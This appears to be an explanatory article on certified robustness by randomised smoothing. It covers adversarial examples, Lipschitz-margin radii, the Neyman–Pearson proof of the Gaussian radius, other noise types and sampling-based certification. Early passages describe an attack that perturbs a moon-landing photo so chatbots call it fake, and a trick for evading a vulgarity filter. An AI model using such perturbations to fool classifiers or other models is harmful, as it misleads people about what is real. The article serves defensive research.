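# Certifying classifiers by randomised smoothing: how the proof works and where it stops working beyond images

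## What does it mean to prove that a classifier cannot be fooled by a small change?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, can alter a machine-learning model's answer. Researchers began to look for such proofs because models that did very well on ordinary data failed on inputs that had been slightly and deliberately altered. Randomised smoothing, the most scalable way of obtaining certificates, takes a vote among the model's answers on noisy copies of the input. It rests on a simpler argument that does not involve noise. If a model's scores change only slowly as the input changes, a small enough change to the input cannot overturn a clear lead for one answer.

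A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which take the input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and compute a score for each class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A spam filter has two classes, while classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, have a thousand.

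### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an altered input that is close to the original but gets a different answer from the classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) expresses this as two conditions, d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f is the classifier, x the original, x′ the altered input, d a measure of distance and ε a small number. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) traces the problem back to spammers, who rewrote their messages to get past filters. Deep image classifiers later turned out to have the same weakness, and the changes that fool them can be too faint for a person to see.

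Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered the best-known photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing by shifting each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When they asked ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking whether the event in the picture was real or fabricated, its answer was that the image was fake. They computed the change without access to the model's internals, using freely available image networks to push the picture's internal representation towards that of the words "fake news", and the change also worked on ChatGPT. Across eight photographs of well-documented events, the success rate ranged from 37.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% against Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

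The same kind of attack works on text, although a word can't be shifted by 8 steps. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a language model that has to say whether a sentence contains vulgar content. The attacker puts a space in the middle of a swear word and adds "peace peace peace" to the end, hoping the model will answer "no" even though a human reader still sees a vulgar sentence.

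Proving anything about such attacks requires a threat model, the set of changes that the attacker may make. Descriptions of attacks usually also state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's full internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. This knowledge doesn't affect a certificate, because a proof that covers every allowed change covers the ones that a perfectly informed attacker would pick. The proof applies only to the changes in the set, so a proof about pixel shifts of 8 steps doesn't cover stickers on a stop sign.

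### Why surviving known attacks is not enough

Many defences come with tests instead of proofs. Their designers run the attacks they know of and report how often the classifier withstands them. Any error in this figure overstates the classifier's robustness. A successful attack shows that the classifier can be fooled, because it produces an adversarial example, but a failed attack may have missed one that exists.

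Defences have repeatedly failed in this way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, said that a defence should withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones, and that its designers should try an adaptive attack, which is built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Defences still failed after designers took this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks.

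A common reason is gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error. A defence can distort the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so attacks that follow it fail while others still work. *Keep It Real* (2025) documents a case with Hyperprior, a defence that compresses an image and rebuilds it before classification. Hyperprior did well against attacks that computed gradients through the defence itself, but its accuracy collapsed when the attacker replaced the defence with a differentiable approximation or did not use the defence's gradients at all.

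A certificate proves that no allowed change will fool the classifier, including changes that no attack has tried. The smallest successful change that an attacker has found gives an upper limit on the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example, and a certificate gives a lower limit.

### What a certificate asserts

The certified radius of an input is the size of change, measured by a stated distance, up to which the proof holds. A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius within which an adversarial example exists. Without soundness, a certificate would guarantee nothing. A method is complete if it always produces either a proof or an adversarial example. The methods that scale are mostly sound but incomplete, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that such methods may decline to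 certify an input even when no adversarial example exists.

The proof establishes that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. If ChatGPT had called the untouched moon photograph a fake, a certificate would have guaranteed the same verdict for slightly changed versions of it. In the extreme, a useless classifier that gives the same answer to everything has an unlimited certified radius at every input.

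For this reason researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that also have a certificate at a chosen radius. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its certified accuracy is 90% at radius zero, where it equals ordinary accuracy, and 60% at radius 0.5. Some of the other 300 correct answers may be fragile, and others may be stable even though the method can't prove it. If an attack breaks 200 of them with changes no larger than 0.5, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every such change is between 60% and 70%.

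### Three ways to measure a change

If an attacker turns the three-coordinate input (10, 20, 30) into (13, 16, 30), the change is (3, −4, 0).

- The ℓ2 distance is its straight-line length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ distance is its largest single entry, ignoring the sign, which is 4.
- The ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates that changed, which is 2.

The choice of distance determines which changes an attacker can make. A limit of 4 in ℓ∞ permits (4, 4, 4), which shifts every coordinate modestly and has an ℓ2 length of about 6.9. A limit of 2 in ℓ0 permits (200, −90, 0), which changes two coordinates drastically and leaves the third unchanged.

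The differences become large in images. According to Cohen and colleagues, when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 can alter one pixel by the full 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. The moon-landing attack could change every value by 8 steps. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that change has an ℓ2 length of about 12, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.0 would not rule it out.

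For text, ℓ0 can count replaced words, but it is poorly suited to the vulgarity example, where the attacker makes the sentence longer. For such cases, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, suggest the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other.

### From a lead to a radius

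How can anyone prove something about infinitely many changes without trying them? The usual answer is to bound how fast the scores can move. Write F(x) for the list of class scores at input x. The function F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs, where the double bars stand for ℓ2 length. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes it loosely as a bound on slope: move the input by ε, and the output moves by at most L times ε. Any number larger than L also satisfies the inequality. Proofs can use such an upper bound in place of L, at the price of a smaller radius.

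Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. To change the answer, an attacker has to close that gap. Say the attacker pulls the top score down by a and pushes a rival up by b, so that a + b must reach M. The list of scores then moves by a length of at least √(a² + b²). For a given total, this length is smallest when the two scores share the work equally, a = b = M/2, and it then equals M/√2. But a change of size r to the input can move the scores by at most L · r. As long as L · r stays below M/√2, the lead survives, so the certified radius is

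r = M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama prove this form of the result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). With a margin of 0.7 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49. If the top two scores are 0.8 and 0.1, each would have to move by 0.35 for them to meet at 0.45, and no input change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.49 can cause this. Lower-scoring classes have a larger gap to close, so the same radius covers them.

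The argument also works for other distances, with a different factor. For the ℓp distance, Luo and colleagues give the denominator as 2^(1−1/p) times the constant L. The denominator is 2L for ℓ∞ because that distance limits only the largest single change, so the top score can fall and the rival score can rise by the full amount at once.

A large margin does not guarantee a large radius. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the margin ten times larger, but it also makes the Lipschitz constant L ten times larger, so the radius, which depends only on their ratio, stays the same. A single run of the network is enough to compute the margin, but L is much harder to determine.

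### Global and local constants

The definition above is global because it covers every pair of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs within a neighbourhood of the input under study. Hein and Andriushchenko used the local version in 2017 to give the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. Their theorem uses a bound on how steeply the gap between the winning class's score and each rival's can change inside a ball of radius R around the input. Dividing each gap at the input by its bound and taking the smallest result gives a certified radius, which is capped at R because the bounds hold only inside the ball. One therefore tries different values of R and keeps the largest certified radius. No √2 appears, because the theorem bounds changes in the gap directly instead of changes in the whole list of scores.

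They also explained why a global constant works poorly here. A good classifier is nearly flat across large regions and changes sharply at the borders between classes. The steepest border sets the constant for every input, including those deep inside a flat region. Suppose the constant is 1 near some input but 20 at a distant border. With a margin of 0.7, the local constant gives a radius of 0.49 (if the flat neighbourhood reaches that far), while the global one gives about 0.025. In their experiments, the local bounds on the constant were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

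A second source of looseness may be worse. In practice, nobody uses the true global Lipschitz constant of a deep network. Instead, people bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. This takes less computation, but it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is always the direction the next layer stretches most. The error compounds with depth. Delattre and Cao cite a 110-layer linear network with a constant of about 235, for which the product is roughly 10¹⁰.

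Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on a small image network with ordinary training. Their computed bound was about 40 times larger than their estimate of the true global constant, which was only 1.13 times larger than their estimate of the local one. Their search for steep points could have missed steeper ones, and they tested only one small network. Still, the results suggest that the calculation loosened the bound far more than the choice of a global constant did. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack needed a change of 0.97. When they trained a network to keep the computed bound small relative to its margins, the median certified radius rose to 1.02. The looseness therefore comes from applying the margin argument to ordinary networks, rather than from the argument itself.

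Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding the exact global Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. This means no known method is fast in every case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result from ℓ2 to the other ℓp distances, including ℓ∞.

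The Lipschitz constant is still hard to compute in general when restricted to a neighbourhood. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed under a standard conjecture that no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation of the local constant for the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) or for ℓ∞. They also built an exact solver, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case, and they did not expect it to scale to large image classifiers.

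*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng and colleagues, 2018) extends the local guarantee from smooth functions to ReLU networks, which have kinks, then estimates the steepest slope near an input by measuring the slope at many points and extrapolating. The result can be a good estimate, but it is not a certificate, because the steepest point may lie between the samples. A sound method needs a bound that holds at every point. One way to get such a bound with little computation is to fix it before any input arrives, either by building the network from layers that cannot magnify a change or by using a smoothed classifier, which returns the answer a network gives most often on noisy copies of the input.

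## How does a vote over noisy copies make any classifier provably smooth?

The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier f gives most often on noisy copies of the input x. As x changes, each class's share of the votes changes gradually, even if f switches abruptly between classes, and the noise alone determines how fast the shares can change.

The standard choice is Gaussian noise. Every coordinate of the input receives its own random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of these numbers lie between −σ and σ. In symbols,

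g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

P is the probability over the random noise ε, and N(0, σ²I) denotes independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The noise level σ is the same for every input. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so in practice we estimate them from a large sample of noisy copies, but the proofs are easier to follow with the exact values.

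Suppose f takes a single number and answers "cat" above 0 and "dog" below it. With σ = 0.5, the share of "cat" votes is 50% at 0, 58% at 0.1 and 84% at 0.5. The share changes gradually even though f switches abruptly at 0.

The same thing happens with any f, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have largely overlapping distributions. If the attacker's change δ is small compared with σ, f receives nearly the same mixture of noisy copies at x + δ as at x, so it must return nearly the same mixture of answers. Every proof of a smoothing certificate measures this overlap in some way. The certificate applies only to g. The base classifier f is as fragile as before, so running it once on the clean input gives no guarantee.

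### The first guarantees

Others had already tried voting over noisy copies as a defence, but without a proof. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) drew a proof from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing anybody's record. The standard requires enough randomness in the computation that altering one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

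Let X be a noisy copy of x, and Y a noisy copy of the attacked input x + δ. Differential privacy gives, for every class c,

P(f(X) = c) ≤ e^β · P(f(Y) = c) + γ,

and the same inequality with X and Y exchanged. The numbers β and γ limit how much the attacker can change the probabilities, and more noise makes them smaller. Write pA for the probability of the leading class at x and pB for that of the runner-up. Under attack, the leader can fall to (pA − γ)/e^β at worst, while a rival can rise to e^β · pB + γ at most. The leader therefore stays ahead if

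pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β) · γ.

For a given noise level, one looks for the largest attack whose β and γ still satisfy this condition.

Any further computation on a differentially private result is also private, so the proof places no conditions on the layers that come after the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues used this to avoid retraining a large network from scratch. They trained a small noisy network to reproduce its input, placed it in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and briefly tuned the two together. This produced the first certificates for a network of that size.

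Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii by measuring the overlap differently. The Rényi divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions P and Q differ, with an adjustable order α > 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is an average over outcomes drawn from Q. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are a distance ‖δ‖ apart, it equals α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running the noisy copies through f can't increase it. Li and colleagues then worked out how large the divergence between two lists of class probabilities must be before they can have different winners. If the divergence between the clouds is below that threshold, the attack cannot change the answer. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) applies a Rényi argument to noise from the whole exponential family,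 a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

Both certificates are sound, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the smoothed classifier is always more robust than either indicates. Each proof reduces the difference between two clouds of noisy copies to one or two numbers, so it must allow for every change in the vote compatible with those numbers, including changes that no classifier could produce from Gaussian noise.

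### The exact radius

Cohen and colleagues closed the gap in 2019. Their formula uses the function Φ(s), the probability that a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below s. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts that probability back to s. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and returns each other class with probability at most pB, where pA ≥ pB. Then g returns A at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

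R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.7 and pB = 0.2, the radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.84) = 0.34. If we know only that class A receives 70% of the votes, a rival could have up to 30%. Setting pB = 1 − pA simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), and the radius drops to 0.26. With two classes, both formulas give the same radius because the runner-up receives all the remaining votes.

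The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and design, or even a random procedure. It needs only a lower bound on pA and an upper bound on pB, so these probabilities can be estimated carefully rather than computed exactly.

The radius is proportional to σ if the votes stay the same, but heavier noise usually lowers pA by making the input harder to recognise. The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach any point, so f can return A with probability 1 only if it returns A almost everywhere.

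### The proof for two classes

For a fixed attack δ, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer A if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof assumes only that f returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Many classifiers meet this condition and the certificate has to hold for all of them, so the proof uses the worst case, the classifier that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ.

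Imagine an opponent who may design f freely. The opponent has to assign to class A a region of inputs that contains a share pA of the cloud around x, and wants this region to contain as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. Each point z has a price, the ratio of the two clouds' densities there:

density of Y at z / density of X at z.

A low ratio means that z helps to fill the required share at x while adding little to A's vote at x + δ. The opponent's best strategy is therefore to take the points with the lowest ratio first and stop, at some ratio t, when the region contains exactly pA of the cloud around x. Any other region with the same share at x would have to swap some points with a ratio below t for others with a ratio above t, which can only raise A's vote at x + δ.

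The smoothing proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the best statistical test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. The best test is the one that detects the alternative most often for a fixed false-alarm rate. In the smoothing proof, the two distributions are the two noise clouds.

For Gaussian noise the ratio has a simple form. Dividing the two densities gives

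exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where δ·(z − x) is the dot product, which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Nothing else about z matters. The points with a ratio below t are therefore all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Such a region is called a half-space, and the worst possible f is a linear classifier.

The rest of the calculation takes place on a single line, the one through x in the direction of δ. Along this line the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to contain a share pA of the cloud around x, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so A's share falls to

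Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This probability is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), the radius in the theorem. The vote is tied when the centre of the noise cloud is on the boundary.

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the worst boundary is 0.64 from x. An attack of length 0.3 cannot reduce A's share below 75%, whatever f is, but one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

For more than two classes, the proof applies the lemma twice. The leader's vote is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), by the argument above. A rival's vote is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), because it grows most when the rival's region is a half-space in the direction the attack moves the cloud. Setting the two bounds equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

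### What tightness means

The opponent's classifier is a possible base classifier that produces exactly the vote seen at x. If it were the real f, an attack just longer than R in the direction of δ would change the answer. The same construction works in every direction, so Cohen and colleagues proved that for every change longer than R, there is a base classifier that matches the given votes but whose smoothed version is fooled by that change. (This needs pA + pB ≤ 1, so that the leader's half-space and the rival's don't overlap.) The votes at x are therefore not enough to certify any larger region, of any shape, that contains the ball of radius R.

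Tightness in this sense is relative to the information in the votes, so a particular smoothed classifier may be much more robust than its certificate indicates. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves it unchanged and R equals the true distance from x to the boundary, so the certificate is exact. But Cohen and colleagues also construct cases where the certified radius is far smaller than the true one.

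Suppose a classifier f takes a single number as input and returns "dog" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "cat" everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall outside the interval, so "cat" wins narrowly and the certified radius is only 0.1. Moving x in either direction makes the noisy copies land in the interval less often, so "cat" wins at every input and no attack can change the result of the vote. The certified radius is still small because a 54% vote at x = 0 is also compatible with a classifier whose vote changes at a distance of 0.1. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about f than a black-box certificate uses.

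### The same radius from a bound on slope

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius using Lipschitz constants, which the proof above doesn't mention. This connects the radius to the margin argument, in which the top class keeps its lead as long as the scores can't change fast enough to close it.

Let p(x) be the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy of x. How steeply can p change as x moves? Moving x moves the centre of the noise cloud and leaves f where it is, so the calculation differentiates the density of the cloud, which is smooth, and never f itself. In a direction u of length 1, the slope is

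(1/σ) · E[ h(x + σZ) · (Z·u) ],

where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and h is 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere. Noisy copies that lie far forward in the direction u count most. Among all classifiers with the same vote share p, the steepest is therefore the one that returns A on the share p of copies lying furthest forward. This is a half-space again, and it gives the bound

slope ≤ (1/σ) · φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), with φ(s) = e^(−s²/2)/√(2π).

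The function φ is the height of the bell curve. It is greatest at 0, which corresponds to a tied vote, and falls away on both sides, so the bound is tighter when the vote is more lopsided. By symmetry, the bound applies to decreases as well as increases. For σ = 0.5, the vote share can change by at most 0.80 per unit of distance at p = 0.5, 0.35 at p = 0.9 and 0.053 at p = 0.99.

This is a form of local smoothness. The largest value of the bound, 1/(σ√(2π)), holds at every input, so it is a global Lipschitz constant. The bound is smaller where the vote is lopsided, and it can be calculated from the vote at that input, whereas an ordinary network's output does not provide such a bound.

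The bound gives a radius once the vote is measured by the score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) instead of p(x). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where the vote changes slowly. The slope of the score is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The same factor appears in the bound, so it cancels, and the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ everywhere. With two classes, the attacker has to lower the score from Φ⁻¹(pA) to Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, which takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more classes, the leader's score can fall at a rate of up to 1/σ while a rival's rises at the same rate. The gap between them therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, which gives the factor of one half in the theorem's formula.

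Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, independently proved the same Lipschitz bound from Cohen and colleagues' half-space lemma. They needed it for scores that are not votes, so they replaced a score of, say, 0.3 with a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The average stays the same, and the lemma applies to the coin because it also covers random functions. The bound therefore holds for any score between 0 and 1. They used it to certify saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer. The certificate guarantees that a certain number of the highest-ranked pixels stay near the top of the ranking after any small enough attack.

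### What the sharper proof gains

The simplest slope argument uses only the global bound, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.5. With two classes and pA = 0.9, the vote has to fall by 0.4 to reach a tie, so the certified radius is 0.4/0.80 = 0.50. The theorem gives a larger radius of 0.64 because the vote cannot fall at the maximum rate throughout. Its rate of fall is at most 0.35 at the start and can reach 0.80 only at the tie.

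At pA = 0.99 the radii are 0.61 and 1.16. Under the global bound even a unanimous vote could not earn a radius above 0.63, while the theorem has no such ceiling. (Salman and colleagues also state a global bound, but their constant is twice as large as necessary and would halve these radii. They bound the size of a score by 1, although subtracting one half from a score between 0 and 1 leaves the slope unchanged and makes the size at most one half.)

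Applying the older formulas to the same votes shows how much the certified radius depends on the proof. All the radii below are for two classes and σ = 0.5.

| Method of proof | Radius at pA = 0.9 | Radius at pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Rényi divergence (Li and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Global slope bound | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Exact worst case (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.64 | 1.16 |

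Every row uses the same classifier, noise and votes, but at pA = 0.99 the exact proof certifies about four times the distance that the first proof does.

### Other noise certifies other distances

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 distance because it is the same in every direction, so the damage an attack can do depends only on its ℓ2 length. Other distances suit noise of other shapes. The clearest case is ℓ1, under which the change (3, −4, 0) has size 3 + 4 = 7.

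Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|s|/λ) in each coordinate, with a sharp peak at 0 and heavier tails than a bell curve. The number λ sets its spread. Lecuyer and colleagues already used it for ℓ1 certificates, and with two classes the proof takes only a few lines. Shifting the noise by δ changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(‖δ‖₁/λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 size of the attack. The rival's share, which starts at 1 − pA, can therefore grow by no more than this factor. It stays below one half as long as

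‖δ‖₁ < −λ · log(2(1 − pA)).

Li and colleagues derive the same radius by letting the order α of the Rényi divergence go to infinity, and report that the radius is tight for two classes.

Uniform noise shifts each coordinate by a random amount between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube. Moving the cube a distance s along one axis puts a fraction s/(2λ) of it outside its original position, and for a shift δ along several axes the fraction is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). No vote share can change by more than that, so the leading class still wins while ‖δ‖₁ < λ(2pA − 1). Here the slope limit is the same at every vote share, and the simple margin argument gives the exact answer.

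In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) gave one rule for these cases. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, and its density is symmetric and proportional to e^(−φ(s)) for a convex function φ (not the bell curve here), the tight ℓ1 radius is the value below which a share pA of the one-dimensional noise falls. For Gaussian noise this is σΦ⁻¹(pA), the same as the ℓ2 radius. They also generalised the slope proof by finding the fastest rate at which a rival's share can grow from each starting value, then adding up the distance an attacker must move the input to raise that share from 1 − pA to one half.

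The table below compares the three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second column gives the fastest rate at which a rival class's share of the vote, q, can grow per unit of ℓ1 distance.

| Noise | Fastest growth of the rival | ℓ1 radius at pA = 0.9 | ℓ1 radius at pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | q/λ | 0.57 | 1.38 |
| Gaussian | φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ, with φ the bell curve | 0.64 | 1.16 |
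| Uniform | 1/(2λ) | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the winning class has 90% of the vote and the smallest when it has 99%. Under Laplace noise, a rival class's tiny vote share can grow only slowly as the input changes, so near-unanimous votes give large radii. Uniform noise can never certify a radius larger than λ, which is 0.87 here.

These formulas don't determine which noise is best in practice, because the same network produces different votes under each. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, uniform noise gave higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise at every ℓ1 radius they reported, from 0.5 to 4. However, changing the noise does not work for every distance. For ℓ∞, the radius that votes alone can certify shrinks as inputs gain more coordinates, and words need noise that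 makes discrete changes instead of adding numbers.

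## How is a smoothing certificate computed, and how good are the results?

The theorem turns the top-class probability pA into a certified radius, but nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling and use a lower bound that is very unlikely to exceed the true value. The proof therefore has a small probability of error, α, which the user chooses in advance and usually sets to 0.001.

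### The certification algorithm

To certify an input x, the algorithm takes four steps.

1. It runs the base classifier f on a few noisy copies of x, usually 100, and picks the most frequent answer, A.
2. It runs f on many fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and counts how often f returns A.
3. It computes a lower bound on pA from this count.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains, which means that it returns neither an answer nor a radius.

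Step 2 uses fresh copies because the winning class's share of the first vote is, on average, slightly higher than its true share. Reusing those votes would bias the bound upward. If the small sample picks the wrong class, the algorithm almost always abstains, because a class with less than half of the true vote will almost never get a bound above one half. The runner-up's share needs no separate estimate because it can be at most one minus A's share.

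The lower bound on pA comes from a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The bound is the value of pA at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is exactly α. A lower pA would make such a count even less likely, so the bound exceeds the true pA in at most one run in a thousand.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of 100,000 votes go to A. The lower bound on pA is 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, and the radius is 0.63. If we knew that pA was exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64, so estimating pA from samples reduces the radius by only about 0.01.

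Using a finite number of votes reduces the certified radius much more when the vote is unanimous. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives the lower bound p = α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, or 1.91 when σ = 0.5. This is the largest radius the vote can certify, so even a classifier that returns A for every input, whose true radius is unlimited, would get a certificate of only 1.91.

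| Votes, all for A | Lower bound on pA | Largest possible radius | The same for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 votes, but their formula gives about 218,000, and 5σ would need 24 million. More votes help even less when the vote is not close to unanimous. If 90% of the votes go to A, raising the total from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the radius only from about 0.55 to 0.63. In practice, certifying larger radii means using more noise.

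### What the certificate covers

If the algorithm returns A and a radius, then with probability at least 99.9% the smoothed classifier g returns A everywhere within that radius. The probability is over the random noise drawn during certification and applies to each input separately, so among 10,000 certified images, an average of up to ten certificates could be false. Published figures are therefore approximate certified accuracies, although Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for these errors makes a negligible difference.

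The guarantee concerns g, which is defined by exact probabilities. A running system can only estimate g's answer by sampling, and it uses far fewer votes than certification does. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure takes, say, 100 votes and returns the leading class only if a statistical test shows that its lead over the runner-up is not due to chance. Otherwise it abstains. If all 100 votes go to just two classes, the leader needs at least 67 of them at α = 0.001. The probability that the procedure returns a class other than g's answer is at most α.

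The certificate rules out a wrong answer, but an attacker may still be able to make the system abstain. A change slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave A with only just over half of the vote, a majority too narrow for 100 votes to confirm. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and no attack, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### Making the base classifier accurate under noise

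The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy inputs correctly. An ordinary classifier has not been trained on such images, and the noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.91. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images gave a certified accuracy of 0.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 41.4% when the network was trained on noisy images.

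Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al. used this simple remedy, adding fresh noise with the same σ to every training image. In 2019, Salman, Yang et al. combined it with adversarial training. They searched for small changes to the training images that fooled the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier to give the right answer on noisy copies of the changed images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%.

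Both methods require training a large network to handle noise, and usually a separate one for each noise level. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier combined. The denoiser's quality affects only the size of the radius, not whether the certificate holds. The first denoisers were not good enough, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

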